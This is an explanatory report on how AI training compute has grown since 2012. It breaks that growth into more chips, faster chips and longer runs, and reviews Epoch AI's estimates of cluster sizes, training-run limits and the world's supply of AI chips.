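The third era is the most debatable part of the paper. Sevilla and colleagues thought that companies with unusually large budgets had started a separate trend in late 2015 with DeepMind's AlphaGo, using about a hundred times as much training compute as the ordinary trend. They chose which models belonged to it by eye, then picked a statistical threshold that reproduced their choice. Other thresholds give similar doubling times, between 10.3 and 11.6 months, but the researchers acknowledged that the data allow other interpretations.

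They also checked OpenAI's result. Their data give a doubling time of 3.7 months from AlexNet to AlphaZero, so OpenAI's small sample did not distort its estimate for those years. From AlphaZero to early 2022 the doubling time is 4.5 months, but across both periods it is 5.7 months, slower than in either. This is possible because the fitted line for the earlier period ends at about 10²¹ FLOP and the line for the later period starts at 5 × 10¹⁹, twenty times lower. Presumably the sample for 2016 and 2017 contains more of the very expensive projects. A growth rate estimated from both flagship projects and ordinary research depends heavily on the proportion of each.

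Alex Lyzhov looked only at the largest runs and found that growth had slowed sharply. In *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021), he counted about ten doublings of training compute between 2015 and 2018 and less than one between 2018 and 2021. Staying on OpenAI's trend line would have required training a model with about 100 times the compute of GPT-3. In *AI and Compute* (2022), Lohn and Musser warned that growth at OpenAI's rate could not last.

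### The AlphaGo outliers and the slowdown around 2018

Two programs from 2017, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, probably account for much of the difference between OpenAI's rate and Lyzhov's. They used far more compute than other systems of their time, and most of it went into simulating games to produce training data. DeepMind could spread this work over many chips because the games could run at the same time. These programs are therefore a poor guide to how many chips other developers could use at the time.

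An outlier in the middle of a series makes growth look faster before it and slower after it. OpenAI's series ended with two outliers, AlphaGo Zero and its successor AlphaZero. Lyzhov measured later growth from about the same point, and GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, needed only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. But the outliers can't explain all of the early growth, because compute rose about 4,000-fold from AlexNet to Neural Architecture Search, doubling roughly every four months.

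Sevilla and colleagues found that training compute doubled every 8.5 months among models that set a new compute record between 2016 and 2022, or every 7.5 months if the two programs are left out. The paper's text gives a year instead of 8.5 months.

By 2024 Epoch AI had three times as many estimates of training compute as the 2022 paper. The compute used to train frontier models, meaning those among the ten largest at their release, grew by an average of 5.3× a year from 2010 to May 2024. A slowdown around 2018 fits the data better than a constant growth rate, though it could have come anywhere from late 2016 to mid-2019. After the slowdown, compute grew 4.2× a year (90% confidence interval 3.6 to 4.9) if the two AlphaGo programs are excluded, or 3.3× (2.8 to 4.1) if they are included.

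GPT-4's training compute fits the slower growth rates. Epoch AI estimates that training took 3 × 10²³ FLOP for GPT-3, released in May 2020, and about 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, released in March 2023. Starting from GPT-3, growth of 4× a year would have reached 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP by GPT-4's release, and growth of 5× a year would have reached 3 × 10²⁵. Doubling every 3.4 months would have reached about 3 × 10²⁶, fifteen times the estimate for GPT-4.

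Nobody knows for certain why growth slowed. Epoch AI suggests, without much confidence, that experiments before 2018 were small compared with the computing power already available, so developers could scale up quickly by using more of it. Beyond about 10²² FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters and better chips. If this is right, part of the early growth in chip numbers was a one-time catch-up. Sevilla and colleagues list other possible causes, including the chip shortage of 2020 to 2022, limited budgets and the difficulty of splitting very large models across chips. Companies may also have trained large models without disclosing them.

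### From AlexNet to Llama 3.1

Llama 3.1 405B is a good modern counterpart to AlexNet because Meta published nearly all the numbers that the comparison needs. OpenAI worked out AlexNet's compute in two ways. One way is to count the arithmetic. Running the network on one image takes 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps, or 1.5 billion operations. Training takes three times as much, because calculating the gradients is about twice as much work as running the network. The researchers used 1.2 million images, and OpenAI's calculation assumes 90 passes through them:

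1.2 × 10⁶ × 90 × 1.5 × 10⁹ × 3 ≈ 4.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

OpenAI gives 4.7 × 10¹⁷, presumably from less rounded inputs. The other way starts from the hardware, with two cards at a peak of 1.58 trillion FLOP/s, 5.5 days of training and an assumed utilisation of 33%:

2 × 1.58 × 10¹² × 5.5 × 86,400 × 0.33 ≈ 5.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

The results agree closely, but the first is preferable because it doesn't require a guess about utilisation. Performing 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 5.5 days implies that the cards achieved 31% of their peak performance.

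For Llama 3.1, Meta's Llama team reports 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Counting the arithmetic gives the same answer. The model has 405 billion weights, each of which takes part in two operations per token, or six with the gradients, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 405 × 10⁹ × 15.6 × 10¹² ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

On 16,384 H100s, each chip averaged about 400 trillion operations per second, or 40% of its peak of 989 trillion. At that speed the training would take

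3.8 × 10²⁵ / (16,384 × 400 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.8 million seconds ≈ 67 days

All four terms of the compute identity are now available for both models:

| | AlexNet (2012) | Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | Growth | Log share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 2 | 16,384 | 8,192× | 49% |
| Peak FLOP/s per chip | 1.58 trillion | 989 trillion | 626× | 35% |
| Training time | 5.5 days | 67 days | 12× | 14% |
| Utilisation | 31% | 40% | 1.3× | 1% |
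| Training compute (FLOP) | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 81 million× | 100% |

The shares add up to 99% because of rounding. Over the nearly twelve years between the models, training compute grew 4.7× a year. The number of chips grew 2.1× a year, per-chip performance 1.7× and the length of the training run 1.2×.

Transistor density supplied less than half of the improvement in each chip. The GTX 580 had 3 billion transistors on 520 mm² of silicon, and the H100 has 80 billion on 814 mm². The 626× therefore divides like this:

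| Source of per-chip growth | Growth | Share of all compute growth |
|---|---|---|
| Transistor density | 17× | 16% |
| Die area | 1.6× | 2% |
| Operations per second per transistor | 23× | 17% |

Most of the 23× comes from 16-bit numbers and matrix units, which make the H100 about 15 times as fast as it is on ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Density and design are harder to separate than the table implies, because designers could probably include large matrix units only once chips had billions of transistors.

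Transistors per chip rose 27-fold between the GTX 580 and the H100, short of the roughly 50-fold rise that a strict Moore's law would have given. The total area of silicon used to train one model grew from about 10 square centimetres to 13 square metres. More chips and larger chips together account for 52% of the growth in compute, more than three times the share from denser chips.

### How much two runs can tell

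The main shares aren't very sensitive to errors, because the total growth is so large. If any one term were off by a factor of two, its share would change by less than four percentage points. For example, Meta ran part of the training on only 8,192 chips. If it had done so throughout, the run would have taken about 125 days, and the share from more chips would fall from 49% to 46%. Starting from a different model also changes the shares little. OpenAI's sample includes another 2012 network, called Dropout, that trained on a single GTX 580 for four days. Starting from Dropout, the shares are 51% for more chips, 34% for faster chips, 15% for longer training and 1% for utilisation.

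A shorter comparison is less stable. According to *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023), which quotes Meta's description, the largest first-generation LLaMA model trained on 2,048 A100s for about 21 days at 49% utilisation. Compute grew about 67-fold from that run to Llama 3.1, in less than a year and a half. More chips again account for about half of the growth, but longer training and faster chips now account for 28% each, and falling utilisation contributes minus 5%. Density accounts for only about 10%, because it grew just 1.5× between the A100 and the H100.

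Utilisation has no clear upward trend in such figures. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which trained much smaller models, averaged 56% of peak on 128 H100s. *MLSYSIM* (2026), a paper on modelling AI infrastructure, reports 46% for a run on 6,144 of Google's TPU v4 chips. Meta got 43% with 8,192 chips and 41% with 16,384. It attributes the drop to keeping the batch the same size, which left each group of chips with fewer examples to work on.

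AlexNet and Llama 3.1 are also not a random pair, because both are unusually well documented. Nor was Llama 3.1 the largest model of its time. Epoch AI estimates that training Google's Gemini Ultra, from 2023, took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Rahman (2024) notes in *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016* that Google used more chips for it than Meta used for Llama 3.1, but Google did not disclose the exact number.

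Two endpoints also can't show when the growth happened. Rahman takes the 800 chips of Neural Architecture Search as the starting point for 2016, which gives a 20-fold increase to Llama 3.1. The increase from AlexNet's two chips to those 800 was 400-fold, so on a logarithmic scale two thirds of the growth in chip numbers came in the first four years. However, those 800 chips were training thousands of small networks. Google's translation system of the same year, a single large model, used 96. With that as the midpoint, only 43% of the growth in the number of chips training one model, on the same scale, came before the end of 2016.

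## Since 2018, what share of training compute growth has come from more chips?

More chips account for about 40% of the growth in training compute since 2018, according to Epoch AI's analysis of the largest models. Longer training runs account for about a third, and faster chips for a little over a quarter. Epoch AI fitted trends to 63 models, so its result depends less on the choice of models than the comparison of AlexNet with Llama 3.1 does. Other Epoch AI figures suggest that more chips have contributed closer to half of the growth in training compute for the largest language models since 2020.

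### How Epoch AI divided the growth

Epoch AI started with its database of models and removed those made by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further for a particular purpose. From the rest, it kept models released in 2018 or later that were among the ten largest by training compute when they came out.

For the remaining 63 models, Epoch AI recorded the number of chips, their peak speed and the length of the training run, where it could find them. When the number format was unknown, it assumed 16-bit arithmetic on matrix units for chips that have them, and used the 16-bit or 32-bit speed of the ordinary circuits for other chips. It left two models out of the trends for chip numbers and chip speed because they were trained on more than one type of chip.

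It then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of each quantity. For the number of chips, the line is

ln(number of chips) = a + b × time in years

and a slope of b means growth by a factor of e^b each year. A slope of 0.525, for example, means 1.69× a year.

A few unusual models could tilt such a line. To see how much this mattered, Epoch AI drew 500 random samples from its list, putting each model back after drawing it, so that a sample could contain one model twice and miss another entirely. It fitted the lines again for every sample. Statisticians call this bootstrapping. In 80% of the samples, the growth rate fell within the range in the third column:

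| Quantity | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Log share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50 to 1.91 | 41% |
| Training time | 1.53× | 1.37 to 1.71 | 33% |
| Per-chip performance | 1.41× | 1.36 to 1.48 | 27% |
| Training compute, fitted directly | 4.17× | 3.74 to 4.62 | |

The log shares take only a few lines to work out. The three logarithms add up to

ln 1.69 + ln 1.53 + ln 1.41 = 0.525 + 0.425 + 0.344 = 1.294

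and each share is one logarithm divided by this sum:

- more chips: 0.525 / 1.294 ≈ 41%
- longer training: 0.425 / 1.294 ≈ 33%
- faster chips: 0.344 / 1.294 ≈ 27%

Epoch AI calculated the shares separately for each of the 500 samples, and its median for more chips is 40%. The reported shares add up to 101% because of rounding.

Per-chip performance grew 1.41× a year, doubling every two years. That matches the pace of Moore's law, but transistor density supplied only part of the gain. Between Nvidia's V100 and H100, density rose 3.8× and 16-bit speed rose 7.9×, so density accounts for 64% of the speedup on a log scale. If the same proportion held for all 63 models, denser transistors would account for about 17% of the growth in training compute, less than half the share that came from more chips. This estimate is rough, partly because Google trains its models on its own TPUs.

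Longer training accounts for more than twice the 14% share of growth found between AlexNet and Llama 3.1, and the other two shares are correspondingly smaller.

### Why the factors don't multiply to the total

More chips account for 37% of the 4.17× annual growth in training compute that Epoch AI measured directly, longer training for 30% and faster chips for 24%. The other 9% is left over because the three growth rates multiply to only 1.69 × 1.53 × 1.41 ≈ 3.65× a year, which is lower than the measured rate by a factor of about 1.14.

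Epoch AI attributes the gap to missing data. A developer may disclose how many chips it used but not for how long, so each trend is based on a somewhat different set of models. When Epoch AI used only the models with all three numbers and multiplied them together before estimating growth, the product grew 4.27× a year (3.58 to 4.93). The difference from 4.17× is not statistically significant.

Rising utilisation would be another natural explanation for the gap. But the 4.27× leaves out utilisation too, and it doesn't fall short.

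The close match between 4.27× and 4.17× is weaker confirmation than it looks. When Epoch AI can't count the arithmetic operations in a model's training, it estimates the compute from the number of chips, their speed and the training time. For those models, the two trends are calculated from the same inputs, so they must agree.

### How much the result depends on Epoch AI's choices

The ranges for chip numbers and training time overlap, so we can't be certain which grew faster. If we treat the estimates as independent, with roughly normal errors on a log scale, there is about a 78% chance that the number of chips grew faster than training time, and about a 96% chance that it grew faster than per-chip performance. The estimates aren't independent, since they come from many of the same models, but Epoch AI is right to call more chips only "likely" the most important factor.

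When Epoch AI defined the largest models as the top five at release instead of the top ten, the share of growth from more chips rose from 40% to 48%. Using the top fifteen gave results close to those for the top ten. None of the differences is statistically significant.

The starting year mostly affects the estimate of chip speed growth. If the data start in 2017, per-chip performance grows about 1.6× a year instead of 1.4×, presumably because a series that starts in 2018 misses part of the jump from the V100, the first Nvidia chip with matrix units, which came out in 2017. At 1.6×, with the other two rates unchanged, more chips account for 37% of the growth, faster chips for 33% and longer training for 30%.

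Epoch AI had utilisation estimates for only 22 models, so it left utilisation out of the main result. Among those models, utilisation rose about 1.1× a year (1.0 to 1.2), which would account for 7% of the growth in training compute (90% interval 0 to 12%). Including it would lower the share from more chips to about 38%.

Chip speed jumps whenever developers move to a new generation, so a straight line is also an odd way to model it. Epoch AI fitted a series of steps instead, and the yearly rate did not differ significantly from the straight-line estimate (p = 0.79).

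The assumption about number formats could matter more in future. If developers trained their newest models in 8 bits without disclosing it, Epoch AI's assumption of 16 bits would underestimate the chips' speed by about half. Correcting that error over seven years would add about 10% a year to per-chip growth.

### Overall growth in training compute

Epoch AI has published several growth rates for training compute, and they differ mainly in which models they cover:

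| Models | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1× | 3.7 to 4.6 |
| All notable models, later data | 2010 to September 2025 | 4.7× | 4.3 to 5.2 |
| Ten largest models at release | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2× | 3.6 to 4.9 |
| All notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5× | 7.4 to 12.2 |
| Ten largest language models at release | mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0× | 3.1 to 7.3 |
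| Five largest language models at release | since 2020 | 5× | 4 to 6 |

A model counts as notable if it is widely cited or used, set a record, or has historical importance. The often-quoted growth rate of 4.4× a year since 2010 is the headline figure of an Epoch AI analysis, but the results in that analysis, from 428 models, give 4.7×. The headline figure probably comes from an earlier version of the data.

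The 9.5× growth rate for notable language models is high because they were catching up. They started out much smaller than the largest game-playing and image systems, and Epoch AI estimates that they drew level around mid-2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3. After that, the largest language models grew about 5× a year. Growth within individual companies was similar, at 5.3× a year for OpenAI's top models, 4.9× for Google DeepMind's and 7.1× for Meta's, although all three estimates are imprecise.

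The 4.2× a year since 2018 and the 4.17× in the decomposition are nearly identical, but both come from the same database, so neither confirms the other. A cruder check compares two record-setting models. Epoch AI estimates that training took 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP for GPT-3 (May 2020) and 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for xAI's Grok 4 (July 2025), which is growth of 4.2× a year.

### How much longer training runs have become

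Growth of 1.53× a year is very fast for the length of a training run. Over seven years, it would make runs about 20 times as long, for example 100 days instead of five.

In a later analysis, Epoch AI found that training time grew more slowly, at 1.4× a year (90% interval 1.3 to 1.5). The analysis covered 38 language models released since 2020, each among the five largest when it came out. The ranges of the two estimates overlap.

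Training compute for the five largest language models grew 5× a year. If training time grew 1.4× a year, the number of chips, their speed and their utilisation together grew about 3.6× a year. With per-chip speed growing between 1.4× and 1.6× a year and no change in utilisation, the number of chips grew between 2.2× and 2.6× a year. More chips would then account for 50% to 58% of the growth in compute, or 44% to 52% if utilisation also rose 1.1× a year. These results are close to the 48% that Epoch AI found for the top five. The calculation shares a weakness with the original decomposition, because the models with known training times are not the full set behind the 5× figure.

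Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) implies even faster growth in chip numbers. It projects that the purchase cost of the hardware for the largest training run will grow about 3× a year and the price of a chip 1.0× to 1.2×, so the number of chips would grow 2.5× to 3× a year. It also projects that the length of the largest run, about 100 days at the start, will grow by only 13% a year. On these assumptions, nearly 70% of the growth in training compute comes from more chips. But the 13% is a forecast, and the data on actual clusters are closer to the decomposition. Pilz and colleagues found that the number of chips and the performance per chip each grew 1.6× a year.

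More chips come first, or tie for first, on all of these figures. Training time is the factor on which they disagree most.

### The nine-month limit

Training runs can't keep lengthening at this pace for much longer, at least not economically. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, considered a developer with a fixed budget who must finish training by a deadline. If the developer buys chips and starts at once, the run lasts longer. If it waits, the same money buys more computing power. The compute it gets per dollar is proportional to

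e^(g × S) × (T − S)

where S is the starting date, T the deadline and g the yearly rate at which hardware improves per dollar. Waiting a little longer improves the hardware at a rate of g, but uses up a fraction 1/(T − S) of the remaining time. Waiting pays as long as the gain is larger than the loss. The two are equal when

T − S = 1/g

so the best length for a run is 1/g years. In 2022 Sevilla and colleagues estimated g at 0.281 for hardware, which gives 3.6 years.

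Algorithms improve as well, so a developer who waits also needs less compute for the same result. The two rates add up. Epoch AI's later estimates are 1.35× a year for hardware price-performance and 3× a year for algorithms:

1 / (ln 1.35 + ln 3) = 1 / (0.300 + 1.099) ≈ 0.71 years ≈ 8.6 months

The 90% interval is 6.1 to 14.2 months. Most of the uncertainty comes from how fast algorithms improve. The limit is about 12 months if they improve 2× a year and under six months if they improve 6× a year. Hardware matters less. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, reports that chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49× a year since 2023, and using that rate in the formula only lowers the limit to 8.0 months.

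Growing budgets are another reason to delay starting a run. By the 2022 estimates, including budget growth would cut the longest sensible run from 1.2 years to 6.5 months. Epoch AI now leaves it out of its main calculation because a developer can add newly bought chips during a run. In May 2026, Sevilla and colleagues added a case in which developers add chips mid-run while algorithms also improve, which gave a limit of 10.2 months.

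If training time keeps growing 1.4× a year, the largest runs will reach the limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval of August 2025 to September 2029. After that, developers would need more or faster chips to keep training compute growing at the same rate.

The theory describes poorly how developers plan. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, by a student whom Epoch AI researchers mentored in 2023, tested it on 95 training runs. On average, the chips were 2.5 years out of date, which means that most developers weren't timing their runs to get the best hardware. Longer runs also didn't use worse chips than shorter ones from the same year, although the theory predicts that they would. Researchers associated with EleutherAI, a group that trains open models, told the student that hardware and software progress were too unpredictable to plan around. The longest run in the data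 lasted six months, which exceeded the strictest version of the limit, 5.4 months, but none of the others.

Epoch AI replied that developers mostly weigh how much a model is still improving against the disadvantage of releasing it late. It still expected training runs to last no more than about a year. Runs of about 90 days, like the one Epoch AI mentions for Llama 3, are well below all current estimates of that limit, so competition may stop training time from growing before hardware prices do.

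### Missing data and reinforcement learning

Developers publish fewer details about their largest models than they used to. Even in 2023, Epoch AI had training compute estimates for only 44 of that year's 70 notable base models. Run lengths are especially hard to find. The student who tested the nine-month limit started with 746 training runs but kept only 95, mostly because the others had no recorded length.

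This could bias the decomposition in either direction. The true share from more chips is above 40% if the most secretive companies have expanded their clusters faster than the others, and below 40% if they have instead trained their models for longer.

Epoch AI still lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run in a summary of its findings that includes polling data from July 2026. If the compute used in the largest run had kept growing 5× a year, the largest run of July 2026 would have used about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Outsiders can't tell whether nobody has trained such a model or a company has done so without revealing enough for an estimate.

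A real slowdown is plausible because companies have changed how they train language models. Until about September 2024, most of them spent around 100 times as much compute on pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, as on all later training. Then they began to use much more reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) roughly estimates that these methods let a developer cut pre-training compute tenfold and get the same performance. OpenAI very likely used less compute to train GPT-5 than to train its predecessor, GPT-4.5. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute, whereas growth of 5× a year would have multiplied it by 56.

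Epoch AI expected this to be temporary, because developers were increasing reinforcement learning so fast that it would soon make up a large part of the total. The final training run is also only part of a developer's compute. OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development, including experiments, was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, companies use such experiments to find the best way to train a model before they commit to an expensive run.

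Reinforcement learning also makes it harder to decide what counts as training compute. AlphaGo Zero is an extreme example. By older estimates, GPT-3 used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. In Epoch AI's 2025 list of models, the ratio is nearly 500, because the figure for AlphaGo Zero is some 300 times lower. Epoch AI probably no longer counts the compute that DeepMind used to simulate games. The same problem arises with language models whenever a developer uses a large model to write training data for a smaller one.

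The number of chips is no longer a single figure either. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, calculates training compute by the method in the EU's guidelines for its AI Act, adding up the compute of each group of identical chips. It counts 32 Nvidia B200s as a separate group because they only ran other models that scored the answers during reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's decomposition has only one chip number and one training time per model. It also leaves out fine-tuned models, so a developer can add a great deal of reinforcement learning to an old base model without affecting the trend.

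Epoch AI does not appear to have updated the breakdown. Its November 2026 dashboard lists the same three sources of growth without new shares, and *AI scaling*, its list of work on the subject, has no newer version among the entries from April to November 2026. The 40% therefore mostly measures the years when pre-training dominated.

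## How fast are the largest clusters and the world's supply of AI chips growing?

The computing capacity of the largest AI clusters has grown between 2.5× and 3.3× a year, depending on the period and the measure. New supply of AI chips is growing about 2.5× a year, after a surge in 2023. Over several years, more chips and better chips have contributed about equally to both. The split can vary widely in any single year because chips improve in steps rather than continuously.

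### Clusters from 2019 to 2025

The best public data on clusters up to early 2025 come from Pilz and colleagues. They gathered data on 501 systems from 2019 onwards and 225 older ones, using company announcements, the Top500 list of supercomputers, Epoch AI's database of models and web searches. To qualify, a system had to be on one campus, use chips suited to AI, and reach at least 1% of the performance of the leading system at the time.

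Pilz and colleagues think they found only 10–20% of the world's AI computing capacity. Their coverage of the largest systems is better, and includes about half of those used for the 25 largest training runs. Google's systems are a notable gap, because the company publishes little about where it installs its TPUs.

The growth rates come from 57 systems that were among the ten fastest in the world when they opened. Performance here means the advertised 16-bit speed of all the chips added together, without sparsity:

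| Quantity | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | 2.5× | 2.4 to 2.7 |
| Number of chips | 1.6× | 1.5 to 1.8 |
| Performance per chip | 1.6× | 1.5 to 1.7 |
| Hardware cost | 1.9× | |
| Power | 2.0× | |
| Performance per watt | 1.34× | |

More chips and faster chips each account for half of the growth in performance on a log scale. In Epoch AI's breakdown of training runs, more chips accounted for somewhat more, about 60% when training time is excluded. The uncertainty intervals are wide enough that both results could be right.

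In the other rows, cost and power both grew faster than the number of chips, so hardware cost per chip rose about 1.2× a year and power per chip about 1.25×. The power and efficiency figures are slightly inconsistent, since dividing the 2.5× growth in performance by the 2.0× growth in power gives an efficiency gain of 1.25×, not 1.34×. Elsewhere in the paper, power doubles every 13 months, or 1.9× a year, which fits better.

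Companies' leading clusters improved 2.7× a year, compared with 1.9× for those of governments and universities. If training runs also became 1.53× longer each year, as Epoch AI estimated for the period since 2018, compute per run could grow 2.7 × 1.53 ≈ 4.1× a year without any change in utilisation. This almost exactly matches the growth in compute that Epoch AI measured for the largest training runs.

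Performance per chip grew faster in these clusters than the 1.38× a year of 16-bit chips in general. The owners' preference for the best chips can explain the faster growth only because the best chips also improved faster than the rest. If all chips had improved at the same rate, always buying the best would have raised a cluster's performance but not its growth rate. Nvidia's flagship became 7.9 times as fast in the five years from the V100 to the H100, or 1.51× a year, which is within the interval for clusters.

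### Summit and Colossus

In January 2019, the leading system was Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, with 27,648 V100s. In March 2025, it was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 chips, probably 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s (an H100 with more memory). Its hardware cost an estimated $7 billion, or $35,000 per chip. Colossus needed about 300 megawatts, or 1,500 watts per chip, roughly twice what an H100 itself draws.

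| | Summit | Colossus | Growth | Log share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 27,648 | 200,000 | 7.2× | 49% |
| Peak 16-bit FLOP/s per chip | 125 trillion | 989 trillion | 7.9× | 51% |
| Total peak FLOP/s | 3.5 × 10¹⁸ | 2.0 × 10²⁰ | 57× | 100% |

(A footnote in the paper gives Summit ten times this speed. The main text puts Colossus at over 50 times Summit's performance, which is only possible with the lower figure.)

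The split is even, as in the trend, but the growth is much slower. A factor of 57 in a little over six years is 1.9× a year, compared with 2.5× in the trend. Summit was far ahead of its time. Pilz and colleagues found several systems from 2017 and 2018 well above their later trend line, and they left all of them out of the regression because they had little data from those years. They acknowledge that including older systems would probably lower the growth rate for the number of chips.

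The trend that excludes Summit and its contemporaries is probably a better guide to AI training, because those clusters were mostly used for scientific research and nobody was training a model on 27,648 chips in 2019. But some of the growth in that trend comes from AI companies catching up with the size of clusters that governments had already built, which can only happen once.

### The record since 2024

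Epoch AI has tracked the largest AI data centre in the world since August 2024:

| Date | Largest data centre | Capacity (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Google, Papillion | 80,000 |
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 |
| June 2025 | Anthropic-Amazon, New Carlisle | 300,000 |
| October 2025 | Microsoft Fairwater, Atlanta | 370,000 |
| December 2025 | Anthropic-Amazon, New Carlisle | 470,000 |
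| February 2026 | Meta Prometheus | 490,000 |
| March 2026 | Anthropic-Amazon, New Carlisle | 690,000 |
| May 2026 | Meta Prometheus | 760,000 |

Along the fitted line, the record doubles every seven months, or grows 3.3× a year. This is faster than the nine-month doubling time that Pilz and colleagues found, but the series is short and the steps are uneven. From February 2025, when Colossus doubled in size, to May 2026, the doubling time is eight months. The measures also differ slightly, since Pilz and colleagues tracked the top ten clusters at 16 bits and this series tracks only the record holder at 8 bits.

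Epoch AI expected New Carlisle to become the largest known AI data centre again in late June 2026, with 820,000 H100-equivalents. It expected Colossus 2, owned by SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), to pass New Carlisle in July by growing from 560,000 to 1.1 million. In August, *Yapay zekânın gücü 7 ayda ikiye katlanıyor*, an article in the Turkish newspaper Dünya, put the largest known AI data centre at about 1.1 million without naming it, so Colossus 2 probably expanded roughly as expected. Epoch AI projected that three other sites would reach about 1 million in October and November 2026: Meta's Prometheus, OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene and one in Cedar Rapids. None of them would have become the largest. Under the plans known in mid-2026, Google's Goodnight would be the next site to do so, with 2 million in October 2027.

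H100-equivalents measure capacity, which can differ widely from the number of chips. New Carlisle runs on Trainium2, Amazon's own AI chip, which counts as about two thirds of an H100. Its 690,000 H100-equivalents in March 2026 were therefore about a million physical chips. The same capacity would take about 270,000 of Nvidia's B300s, which count as about 2.5 H100s each. New Carlisle had five times as many chips as Colossus had a year earlier, but only 3.4 times the capacity. Counting chips would therefore overstate the growth in this case, and would understate it for a site full of B300s.

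A data centre can also contain more than one cluster or serve more than one developer. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the software company Cursor as users of Colossus 2, and OpenAI and Microsoft as users of the Atlanta site. A site's capacity is therefore best read as an upper limit on what a single training run there could use.

### How Epoch AI estimates chip sales

Chip companies rarely publish how many AI chips they sell. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) explains how Epoch AI estimates the numbers for five chip designers, mostly from financial data.

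For Nvidia, the starting point is the revenue from computing hardware that the company reports each quarter. Epoch AI divides this among chip models using what Nvidia's managers tell investors, then divides each share by an estimated price. In the quarter that ended in January 2025, for example, Nvidia had $11 billion in revenue from Blackwell chips. At around $37,000 per chip, this comes to

$11 billion / $37,000 ≈ 300,000 chips

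Epoch AI assumes that sales were spread evenly within each fiscal quarter, so it assigns about 200,000 of these chips to the last two months of 2024 and the rest to 2025.

Google's numbers take more steps to estimate. Google buys its TPUs from Broadcom, which reported about $20 billion in AI chip revenue for 2025. Roughly 65% of that came from custom processors and the rest from networking. Google probably accounted for about 90% of the custom processor revenue, or some $12 billion. To get a price, You and colleagues estimate what each TPU costs to make and add Broadcom's profit margin. With a margin of 60%, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500. The estimated price of a TPU v6e is around $4,100.

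There is less public evidence about Amazon's chips. Satellite images and company statements suggest that two sites serving Anthropic have about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips. Epoch AI guesses that these are about half of the total, which it puts at 2.5 million. For Huawei, it relies on outside analysts, whose estimates of 2025 production of the company's newest chip, the Ascend 910C, range from about 300,000 to 650,000. Epoch AI uses 600,000. For AMD, it works from revenue and prices, as it does for Nvidia.

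According to Epoch AI, most of the 90% intervals for these estimates span a factor of about two. The estimates for Nvidia are the most reliable because they can be checked against totals given by Jensen Huang. He said that Nvidia had sold 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 generation) and 6 million Blackwells outside China up to October 2025. The Blackwell figure counts dies, two per package, so it corresponds to 3 million packages. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwell packages. The Blackwell estimate is 15% below Huang's figure, which is reasonable for an estimate based on revenue but suggests that the assumed Blackwell prices are a little too high or that too much revenue was assigned to older chips.

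Epoch AI counts chips when the designer delivers them. Some then sit unused for months, so the computing power in use lags behind these figures.

### The world's stock

Epoch AI first estimated the world's stock of AI chips on 8 January 2026, at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, according to The Decoder. Three weeks later, it revised its assumptions about which TPUs Google had bought, which raised its estimate of their total computing capacity by 36% but of their number by only 5%. Adding up the revised quarterly figures gives the stock at the end of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI later found that the stock tripled during 2025. It grew 2.6× between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

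| Date | Stock (millions of H100-equivalents) | Growth over the previous year |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 1.6 | |
| End of 2024 | 6.9 | 4.4× |
| End of 2025 | about 21 | 3× |
| Mid-2026 | about 33 | 2.6× |

The 33 million is 2.6 times the 12.6 million that the quarterly figures give for mid-2025, so revisions to those figures could change it. The 4.4× growth for 2024 is too high because Epoch AI's data for AMD, Amazon and Huawei begin only that year. For Nvidia and Google alone, growth was 3.6×.

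Press reports often present H100-equivalents as counts of physical chips. Business Today's *Hidden AI cost*, reporting on Stanford University's AI Index for 2026, gives the world's capacity as "17.1 million GPUs" in one paragraph and, correctly, as the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s in another. In August 2026, *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, by Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, cited Epoch AI for a figure of about 20 million AI chips in the world's data centres, doubling every nine months. If the figure measures capacity in H100-equivalents, it fits the end of 2025 better than the summer of 2026. By coincidence, designers had also sold about 20 million physical chips by then, so the figure is defensible as either measure, but the doubling time applies only to capacity. The article's projection of 200 million chips by the end of 2028 also makes sense only in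 H100-equivalents.

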